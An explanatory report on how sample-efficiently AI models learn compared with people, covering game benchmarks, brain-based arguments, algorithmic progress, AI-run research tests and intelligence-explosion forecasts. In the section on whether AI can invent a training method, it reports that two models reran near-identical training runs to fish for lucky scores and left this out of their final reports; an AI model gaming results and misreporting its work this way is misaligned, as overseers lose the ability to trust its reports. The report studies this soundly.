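A careful reader could have worked out everything in the additions from the originals, so the first round of fine-tuning had failed for lack of computation rather than information. Han and McClelland's best participants did the same kind of reasoning when they made their lists. People may learn so much from a few sentences partly because they think about them, a step that ordinary fine-tuning leaves out.

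### Practising a board game

A list of facts is easier to learn than a job, so Epoch AI built a test in which models have to improve over many hours. They play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized it. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the opening section once and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

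The first results came out in July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the board game up to 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook, could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games counted. Their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives one expert had reached.

The models were bad at managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, which allows 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points a round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play gets about five. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. A strategy guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though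 a more explicit guide later helped more.

These results were out of date within three months. In October, Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch then banned the card, although the best human player had used it too. According to Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, leading models now score above the median human player on average and occasionally match the best one. Epoch had recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game for this comparison, two of whom dropped out early.

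A model can score highly without learning if it plays well from the start, so Epoch compares each model's best score after eight practice games with its best score when it gets only two games in total. When an outside audit was done in July, the differences were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Extending the series from 10 games to 18 had little effect, so the models' improvement seems to level off early. People's gains are hard to compare with these because Epoch measures them within a single series of games.

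The models have to learn through notes because a playthrough doesn't fit in their input. Whenever the input gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which happens several times per playthrough. The July audit found that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. Allowing longer input before each summary didn't reliably help. Epoch tested five models with an input limit of 250,000 tokens and with a much higher one. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher and three others scored slightly higher, but Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower.

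### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how quickly a player can work out something new. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can take certain actions, but gets no rules, list of objects or stated goal. The foundation first tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as this baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

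The baseline leaves out people who got stuck, so it is harder to match than it sounds. For one public game with nine levels, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* records five people who completed every level and others who completed only five, six or eight.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both models. Scores have since reached the top of the scale. The table combines ARC Prize's figures, including those in its *Results*, with the December figures for the standard software, which come from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

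| Time in 2026 | Model | Score with standard software (percent) | Score with the developer's memory features (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

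The two columns differ in what the model can remember. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official software discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had only the notes it had written. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported the effect of keeping the reasoning and summarizing it when it got too long. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepted such settings as fair if every customer can use them and they were not developed for this test. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

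ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with these features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer per level on average. The model's notes described each game's objects, rules and planned moves in a compact code it had made up. People designed EMPA, the program with built-in assumptions about games, to represent rules as short programs, while GPT-6 Astra arrived at something similar through general training.

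Earlier models may have had much of this ability already. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it has seen so far and use it to plan. The software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent with no change to the model's parameters. Some of the improvement may come from the designers' familiarity with those games. But the system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 76 percent on a competition leaderboard with a much smaller open model. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions, then saved the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful scripts in files. It did not train on the test games.

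A model can finish a game in few actions and still use a lot of computation. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The cost of that run would have paid for roughly 1,470 human attempts. Models match human sample efficiency here by using a lot of computation on each observation, which is consistent with the tradeoff between data and computation in the Slowrun contest.

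The games are also much simpler than most work. ARC Prize points out that their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Developers may have trained newer models on similar games, which would make the test games more familiar to them. This would weaken the result but not make it worthless, since the human players had presumably seen video games before too.

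### Learning after release

The models in these game tests kept the same parameters throughout play. Researchers call the harder goal, a system that keeps what it learns from its work and builds on it, continual learning. The measurable progress in 2026 came mostly from models making better use of notes, files and summaries. On EBR-bench, this raised the gain from about zero to between two and five objectives within a few months.

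Notes may never be enough for some skills. A model can write down that a guard moves every second turn, but a few pages of advice from a chess master can't teach someone to judge a position as well as the master does. People acquire such skills through practice that changes the brain. The equivalent for a model would be to adjust its parameters as it works, but Lampinen and colleagues, like Han and McClelland, found that learning through parameter changes generalizes poorly.

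Han and McClelland suggest treating in-context learning as one part of a larger system that also stores, retrieves and reworks memories. They connect this to an older theory of the brain, in which the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly. Lampinen and colleagues' remedy could provide the slow learning. After a day's work, a model could write out what it had learned and what followed from it, then train on the result. Lampinen and colleagues tested their remedy on small sets of facts, which contain far less than a year of experience in a job.

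Even EBR-bench covers only a short period of learning. Ten playthroughs would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, about a working week, while a new employee may go on improving for years. Models have come closer to people at learning from hours of practice, but these tests are too short to show whether the same is true over months.

### What is left of the evolution objection?

If evolution and childhood explain most of the gap between people and models, the gap should be much smaller after pretraining, and it is. Leading models train on at least 60,000 times as many words as a person encounters by age 20. But in the chess experiment, fine-tuning took only 3.5 times as many rounds as people needed, and in ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed half as many actions as people. Although these ratios measure different things, if people had a learning algorithm thousands of times better than any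 way a trained model can learn, they should have had a large advantage, at least in ARC-AGI-3.

The objection could still be wrong, because pretraining gives a model far more than evolution and childhood give a person. A model trained on trillions of words has probably seen something similar to almost any new task, so it has less left to learn than a person would. Testing with invented words and unfamiliar games reduces this advantage but can't remove it. A more informative test would train a model and a graduate for the same profession from the same material, and compare how much of it each needs to reach the same standard. Until somebody does that, Patel's figure of a hundred professors is a guess about what models need, based on what companies buy.

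Patel's reply remains strongest for learning that has to last. A pretrained model can work out a new game within one long session, but after fine-tuning on new facts, it often can't draw simple conclusions from them. People can both work out new games and reason from newly learned facts. Evolution may have supplied the way they turn recent experience into permanent skill, but if so, it supplied a part of the learning algorithm that current models lack. To add that part, an AI company would need a reliable way to store in a model's parameters what the model already learns quickly from its input, though it might not have to replace pretraining.

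## Can researchers, or AI, find the better algorithm?

The last premise of the argument from human learning is that someone, or some AI, can find the brain's algorithm or one as good. The brain shows that a physical system can learn quickly and retain what it learns from a day's work, as AI companies want their models to do. But knowing that this is possible helps less with finding the algorithm than one might expect.

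### What an existence proof leaves open

The brain is a working example of quick learning, so it sets upper limits on what such learning requires. An ideal learner needs no more data than a person does, if we count what people inherit as data. Its specification also need not be longer than the genome, which holds about 0.78 gigabytes, most of which concerns things other than learning.

But a short specification can be very hard to find. Suppose the specification of a better algorithm takes only 100 bits, about as much as 13 typed characters. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, specifications of that length, and a searcher who learned nothing from near misses would have to try half of them on average. If the 100 bits instead consist of ten independent 10-bit parts, and getting any one part right improves learning a little, the searcher can find the parts one at a time, in at most 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240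 tests.

Even if human learning proves that a better algorithm exists, we can't infer from it when anyone will find one. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. An algorithm that runs well on neurons may also run badly on chips.

### Byrnes's case

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" and language models lack it. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. He also argues that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people with a single brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah.

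Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes concludes that a major idea is still missing, because programmers could turn a correct and complete theory into a program with the abilities of a real cortex. One reader objected that even the right algorithm would look unimpressive without a rich environment and other people to learn from. Byrnes replied that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language although nobody had shown them one. He softened his wording, because a simulation can also fail through bugs or poor training, but he thinks a good enough environment would be easy to build. If he is wrong about that, researchers may already have tried something close to the brain's algorithm and given up on it.

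His guess that one gaming graphics card could run and even train human-level AI rests more on an estimate of the brain's computation than on sample efficiency. He explains the estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons, but assumes at most 10¹⁴ signals a second and one FLOP per signal. That gives 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure.

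Byrnes thinks even this is more than enough, because running an algorithm directly takes much less computation than simulating the cells that run it. He compares the brain to the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. One programmer struggled to make an exact imitation of the console run at full speed on a computer with a clock 1,000 times faster. Imitations that were good enough, but not exact, had run well on computers only about eight times faster.

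In 2023 Byrnes estimated a 75 percent chance that a high-end gaming computer of the time could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumed that people already knew the algorithm and had spent a few years making it efficient. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast of the computing speed needed was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, 3,000 times his figure of 10¹⁴, though for a test he considers much easier.

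Those odds cover running the AI, but *Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim to training. Byrnes expects training to take 1,000 times less computation than language models needed in 2022. By his figure for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten high-end AI chips, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, would need:

2 × 10²² FLOP ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP a second = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

This roughly matches his guess of a couple of weeks on about ten such chips. It also matches his estimate of the brain's computing speed, since 10¹⁴ FLOP a second over 18 years of waking life comes to 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. But the two numbers aren't independent. If Carlsmith's central figure is right and training takes ten times as much computation, the same chips would need nearly eight months.

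### Would it fit on a gaming card?

Memory is a more obvious problem than speed. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse, takes up 100 terabytes at one byte per parameter. That is about 4,000 times the 24 gigabytes on the card Byrnes had in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090. But Byrnes argues that people learn far less than 100 terabytes. He estimates that the brain holds at most 100 billion bits of learned information that can't be compressed further, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. Cannell's guess of 10 terabytes is 800 times larger.

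Even if Byrnes is right about how much people know, a learner may need far more memory while it is learning. Kim and colleagues compressed eight language models into one that kept most of their advantage, but they had to train the eight first. So Byrnes's answer on memory works better for running a finished AI than for training one.

Another objection is that the known ways to learn from less data use more computation. In the Slowrun contest, learning from a third as much data took about 350 times as much chip time. Knoche expects the missing ingredient for human-like learning to need more computation too, although he admits he may lack imagination. But he is generalizing from methods that keep today's networks and learning rule, whereas Byrnes expects the new algorithm to be very different.

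Some current methods also save both compute and data. In on-policy distillation, a small model attempts a task and a stronger model gives feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that this detailed feedback greatly improves compute efficiency and lets developers reuse training data effectively. The savings come partly from the earlier work of training the stronger model.

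The brain's learning rule might also run poorly on a chip, since rules that suit neurons haven't matched backpropagation in large models. One reader of Knoche's post pointed out that graphics cards work best when they process many examples at once, whereas a person has one experience at a time. Byrnes accepts that the algorithm may run much better on one kind of hardware than another, but the better hardware could be chips. He thinks the cerebellum, which contains half the brain's neurons, is mostly a workaround for slow nerve signals that a chip wouldn't need.

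These objections make it doubtful that a single gaming card would be enough, especially for training. They are much weaker against the claim that a better algorithm exists, because an algorithm that needed a thousand such cards would still cost far less to run than today's largest training projects.

### Does simple mean easy to find?

Byrnes argues that the core of intelligence could be simple and worth a fortune, yet still undiscovered. He concedes that profitable technologies seldom arrive many years later than they could have, but gives examples that did, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He writes that its proof might turn out to be elegant and still have taken a great deal of work to discover.

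Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that simple ideas can take years to work out. He thinks a guide of about 30 pages could explain much of how modern language models work, yet the research behind them took many years. He also expects early versions of any new algorithm to be so inefficient that they are first useful only on a huge cluster of chips. In that case, a large company would probably develop it first. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could do it, because people run far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones.

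Another reader used evolution to argue that the search should be gradual. Natural selection improves animals in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. This is the favourable version of the 100-bit recipe, in which partial success shows up in tests. But a third reader pointed out that copying a finished machine is different from developing it. Engineers developed the steam engine by gradually improving cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place.

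Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but says nobody knows. One reader thought that was too soon, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the algorithm. Someone else replied that large training runs have only recently become affordable. If testing the right idea takes a lot of computation, earlier generations could have had the idea but been unable to recognize its value.

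### How much have learning algorithms improved?

Past progress suggests how much ordinary research can find. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve twelve times in eight years, falling by a factor of about 4,000.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks changes to the core learning algorithm account for very little of this. He credits the switch to the Transformer in 2017 and 2018 with a huge improvement. Beyond that and the right settings for it, he estimates a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Using only part of the network for each token contributed a factor of two or three. Five other well-known changes together contributed less than 1.5, and he allows a factor of two for everything else:

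3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9

Following work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes attributes most of the difference from Epoch's figure to how Epoch measures progress. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with model size. If that advantage is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, Epoch's method counts a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years, even if nobody changed the algorithm. Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year is higher still, and Byrnes suspects it counts some hardware improvements twice. He also says he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal.

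Byrnes checked his estimate against nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a reduction of about 600-fold. He suggests the following breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
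| Better training data | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

This breakdown is a guess to show that the numbers can be consistent. If it is roughly right, better data contributed more to progress than better learning algorithms did. Patel also thinks most progress has come from data.

Such estimates leave out some advances. Byrnes excludes methods that train models to reason at length before answering, because their benefits can't easily be expressed as a gain in efficiency. A study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that on some benchmarks these methods improved models as much as the Transformer had. A researcher looking only for more efficient ways to reach the old results would have missed one of the largest advances of the period.

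A tenfold gain in eight years might mean that little room for improvement remains on this path. Byrnes leans towards a view he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The opposing view is that many improvements remain, together worth orders of magnitude, but finding them will take thousands of person-years. Byrnes thinks the history of language models fits the first view better, though he doesn't consider it strong evidence.

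But hardly anyone was trying to save data during those years. Text was plentiful and chips were expensive, so companies tried to get better results from the same amount of computation. Researchers would have had little reason to publish or improve a method that needed a tenth of the text but ten times the computation.

In the Slowrun contest, the saving in data more than doubled between the first entry and March, then grew by only about 30 percent from then until June. The quick early gains suggest that nobody had properly searched for such savings before. Christiano's view predicts the later slowdown, although a few months of one contest is a short record. Because the gains took so much extra computation, they are evidence that data efficiency can improve, but they provide little evidence about compute efficiency and almost none about completely different kinds of learning algorithm.

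### Can AI invent a training method?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026), Epoch AI directly tested whether AI can discover better ways to train AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, and no internet access, to invent a new way to train an already pretrained model. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

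That method was self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO, which Hübotter and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. It deals with a weakness of GRPO, the method that gives a whole attempt one score. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The model answers a question and receives feedback, such as a correct solution.
2. A second copy of the same model gets the question together with the feedback. It reads the original answer and gives its own probabilities for every token along the way. Because it has seen the feedback, it can tell where the answer went wrong.
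3. Training adjusts the model so that, without the feedback, its probabilities move closer to those of the copy that had it.

The loss adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities at each token:

loss = Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) × ln(*p*ₜ(*v*)/*q*ₜ(*v*))

Here *t* is a position in the answer, *v* a possible next token, *p* the model's probability for that token and *q* the probability from the copy given the feedback. Suppose the model gave "112" a probability of 80 percent and "102" 20 percent, and wrote that 17 × 6 is 112. Given the correct solution, the copy assigns 10 percent to "112" and 90 percent to "102". This position adds 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36, to the loss. Where the model and the copy agree, the loss is zero, so the correct parts of the answer stay as they are.

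SDPO therefore uses what a model can learn quickly from its input to change the model's parameters. This is close to the ability that trained models most clearly lack compared with people, but SDPO does it for one exercise at a time, which is still far from learning a job over several months. Hübotter and colleagues also report that SDPO avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old skills, and that it works better with stronger models.

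Neither AI found a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye estimate 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown, and the useful part seems to have come from existing methods rather than anything Sol discovered. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by luck. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report barely mentioned it, and Sol's did not mention it at all. A person would have to check all such work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

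Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test mainly measured whether they could implement the idea. GPT-6 Astra used a partial version of SDPO, without crediting it, and got the highest score of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble making SDPO work even when they had the idea.

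The comparison is harsh on AI because Epoch chose SDPO for having succeeded, whereas most ideas people try fail. A typical research team with the same chip time might not have invented anything as good either. A fairer test would be to give human teams the same starting code and budget and count how many matched SDPO.

Other studies had similar results, though. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The AI company Prime Intellect had models try to improve a training method. Some did far better than others, but none came up with anything fundamentally new. Their best results combined techniques similar to published ones.

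Combining known ideas can still improve sample efficiency. The AI research system Qiushi Engine did this and narrowly led BabyLM's smaller track. On current evidence, AI can already help with gradual searches, where each correct part of an algorithm raises the score.

AI has done much better in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes used as an example of a problem people couldn't solve, was proved with AI in November 2026. He had also expected language models to remain research tools, like a programming library, which now looks like an underestimate. But a computer can check a proof step by step, whereas a new learning algorithm has to be tested in training runs whose results vary by chance. Sol and Fable 5 exploited that variation. Small contests such as Slowrun make testing easier, although a method that works on 100 million tokens may fail on trillions.

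These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the evaluator METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Owen and Bye likewise note that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

AI that can't learn like a person might still discover how people learn, although one reader of Patel's essay thought the plan to use it this way was circular. A search can find an ability that the searcher lacks, as long as there is a way to test for the ability and enough computation to keep trying. Natural selection, for example, produced brains that learn within a lifetime, even though it doesn't learn that way itself.

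### Is it worth looking for?

Some organizations now work on the problem directly, including Q Labs with its Slowrun contest. Thinking Machines Lab presents distillation as a way to get more from the same data and, in Lu's post, as a tool for continual learning.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, thinks the attention to sample efficiency and continual learning is leading the field in the wrong direction. Commenting on Patel's essay, he compared this focus to spending a career fixing one's weaknesses instead of building on one's strengths. He accepts that the brain proves such learning is possible, but says this doesn't guarantee that human-like AI will be the most interesting kind. He thinks building it might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods, while models built with existing technology will be transformative anyway.

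Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works. He said that comparing AI with people helps identify what AI still lacks, and that AI with both human-like learning and the advantages of software would be far more powerful than AI with only one of them. Lambert supports basic research but doubts that it determines what the leading companies do next. They disagree more about how much depends on finding the algorithm than about whether anyone should look for it.

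The answer may differ between developers. A company that can pay thousands of experts for training data can make up for inefficient learning, at least in common kinds of work. Another reader told Lambert that sample efficiency and continual learning look like the only ways for open developers to catch up. If so, open developers have the strongest reason to search for a better algorithm. They also have the fewest chips, so they would benefit most from a method that saves computation as well as data.

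## What does the human benchmark imply for how fast AI could improve?

A software intelligence explosion can't go on forever, so anyone forecasting one has to estimate how much room for improvement is left. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used human learning to make that estimate.

### From a lifetime of learning to a number

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, about ten times the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. A person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed:

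10²⁸ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁴

This AI would therefore have four orders of magnitude of headroom before its training became as compute-efficient as human learning. Davidson and Houlden give a range of two to six orders of magnitude because both numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's compute, based on counting signals between neurons, run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, which alone would produce an equally wide range. If human learning takes 10³⁰ FLOP, as the highest estimates imply, the AI would already be more compute-efficient than people, and this part of the headroom would not exist.

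Human learning is probably not the best possible either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and guess how much each could multiply efficiency:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Study time spent only on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
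| Freedom from the physical limits of neurons | 3 to 100 times |
| The best traits of different people combined in one learner | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share their thoughts directly instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses together gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

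This headroom is in compute, not data. The first step doesn't use the number of words a child hears, so its answer would be the same if children needed ten times as many words but their brains did the same amount of computation. Human sample efficiency affects only the largest factor in the table, where Forethought treats it as a disadvantage because it considers the brain undertrained for its size. That claim is hard to believe if taken literally, and without it the other six factors give three to nine orders of magnitude.

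Much of the headroom also comes from data rather than learning algorithms. At the high end, the three data factors account for 8.5 of the 14 orders of magnitude, while an algorithm better than evolution's contributes at most 1.5.

### How headroom enters the forecast

In the model, software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, when AI takes over the research. After that, each doubling of software adds research labour, and the time until the next doubling changes as follows:

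next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The other constant, *p*, reflects how well researchers work in parallel. At its median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23 percent faster. If *r* is also at its median, 1.2, the second doubling of software takes about 3 percent less time than the first.

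How long progress can keep accelerating depends on how far software is from its limit. In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on.

Headroom also affects the starting value of *r*. Davidson and Houlden estimated that *r* was 1.7 in 2025, based on past research on image recognition and several adjustments. They then assumed that ten orders of magnitude of headroom remained, so *r* would fall by 0.17 for each one used up. Using up three by 2030 would lower *r* to 1.2. If only five had remained in 2025, using up three would have lowered *r* to about 0.7, and progress would slow from the start.

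The simulation draws random values for all these quantities and keeps hardware fixed. It measures the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, which includes both hardware and software gains. Forethought counts each order of magnitude of headroom as one such year because hardware and efficiency gains have recently increased effective training computation about tenfold a year.

| AI progress from software alone | Chance within one year (percent) | Chance within four months (percent) |
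|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57 | 41 |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18 | 12 |

For scale, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden don't trust the exact numbers, but they think AI could easily improve three times as fast as it has recently, and possibly ten times as fast. They don't expect it to improve thirty times as fast without a radically new approach.

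### Is the range too narrow?

The headroom estimate is the weakest part of the forecast, as its authors acknowledge. They estimated some of the gains beyond human learning by asking people with relevant expertise to guess. One reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times and not 3 million. Davidson replied that this factor covers every improvement nobody has thought of yet, that the number is especially poorly grounded, and that a much wider range would be reasonable.

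The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought the top of the range might be too low. He noticed that the high guesses multiplied to fourteen orders of magnitude, not the twelve given in the first version. Davidson corrected the figure but kept the cap at ten. Finnveden also argued that gains this large do happen, since the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted to picking a favourable example. Davidson answered that early transistors were far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas the AI gains in question would have to start from the level of the brain.

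Past progress gives some reason to doubt the high figures. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and it has no clear example of a much larger gain. Byrnes credits changes to the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. But Finnveden observed that these comparisons measure how much less computation a new method needs to reach an old level of performance. Such reductions are limited, because no algorithm could train a human-level AI with only a few thousand operations. Davidson and Houlden's limit beyond human learning concerns how much more a learner could achieve with the same computation, and there may be more room for gains of that kind. Davidson agreed that this weakened the historical objection.

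The amount of room for improvement matters mainly for the most dramatic outcomes. When Davidson raised the upper figure for gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the estimated chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years' progress hardly changed. When Finnveden removed the limit, the chance of ten years' progress rose to about 60 percent.

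### What if headroom is 1, 4 or 8 orders of magnitude?

A single run of the model shows the effect more directly. This example assumes that:

- hardware stays fixed and AI makes software research eight times faster, so that software, which used to double every three months, first doubles in 11 days;
- *p* is 0.3;
- one order of magnitude of headroom equals one year of AI progress, or eight doublings of software, because software accounted for only half of recent progress;
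- *r* starts at either 1.2 or 2.4 and falls evenly to zero at the limit.

| Headroom (orders of magnitude) | Years of progress in the first year if *r* starts at 1.2 | Years of progress in the first year if *r* starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 11 (Forethought's central value) | 4.4 | 10.3 |

With one order of magnitude of headroom, AI makes a year's progress in four months or less and then stops, so its progress over the whole year is no faster than the recent pace. This is close to the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Forethought notes that in 2025 they doubted a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. At the lower value of *r*, increasing the headroom from four to eight orders of magnitude adds only about a year's progress, because progress slows well before the limit.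 At the higher value, software gets close to its limit within the year, so the result depends almost entirely on the headroom.

Human learning is evidence for only the first four of Forethought's orders of magnitude. The rest depend on guesses about how far a learner could surpass the brain. On these assumptions, the human benchmark alone supports about three or four years of progress in one year, if the 10²⁴ FLOP estimate is roughly right and AI can find methods that use computation as well as the brain does.

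The value of *r* is uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate depends on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and call for experiments. Researchers at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran small tests. They found that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate, which would be scarce if hardware were fixed. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of virtual researchers could make limited progress if they can't divide their work well and combine the results. Either problem could end an explosion long before software reached its limit.

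### Would a shortage of data stop it?

The model has no separate input for data, although current AI needs so much of it. In a September 2026 essay, Forethought concluded that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. According to the essay, it would be surprising if the shortage made the explosion take more than twice as long.

One cause of delay is that AI would run out of better work to copy. Companies now improve their data by paying experts or by building exercises from existing software. OpenAI, for example, reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. An AI better than any expert would have to produce its own superior examples, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought expects this to make every later step harder by roughly the same proportion. If two successive improvements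 would otherwise have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and a month and a half, but the second would still come faster than the first.

The other main cause is what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax", the extra effort needed to master techniques that no human has written about. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers while still learning less efficiently than they do, because it will work faster, run in more copies and know far more. Much of that knowledge would come from millions of posts and code files about today's methods. If AI then invented something as important as the Transformer, it would have no such material to learn from, and might fall below human level at using its own invention.

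A few papers by the AI would not solve this, because a learner with poor sample efficiency needs to see an idea used in many ways. The AI could write the missing tutorials, code and exercises itself, but that takes computation, and models often learn less from artificial text than from human text. It could also stick with familiar techniques and miss better ones. Claude Fable 5 had a similar problem on a small scale when it failed to get SDPO to work as well as its inventors had, even though it had their paper.

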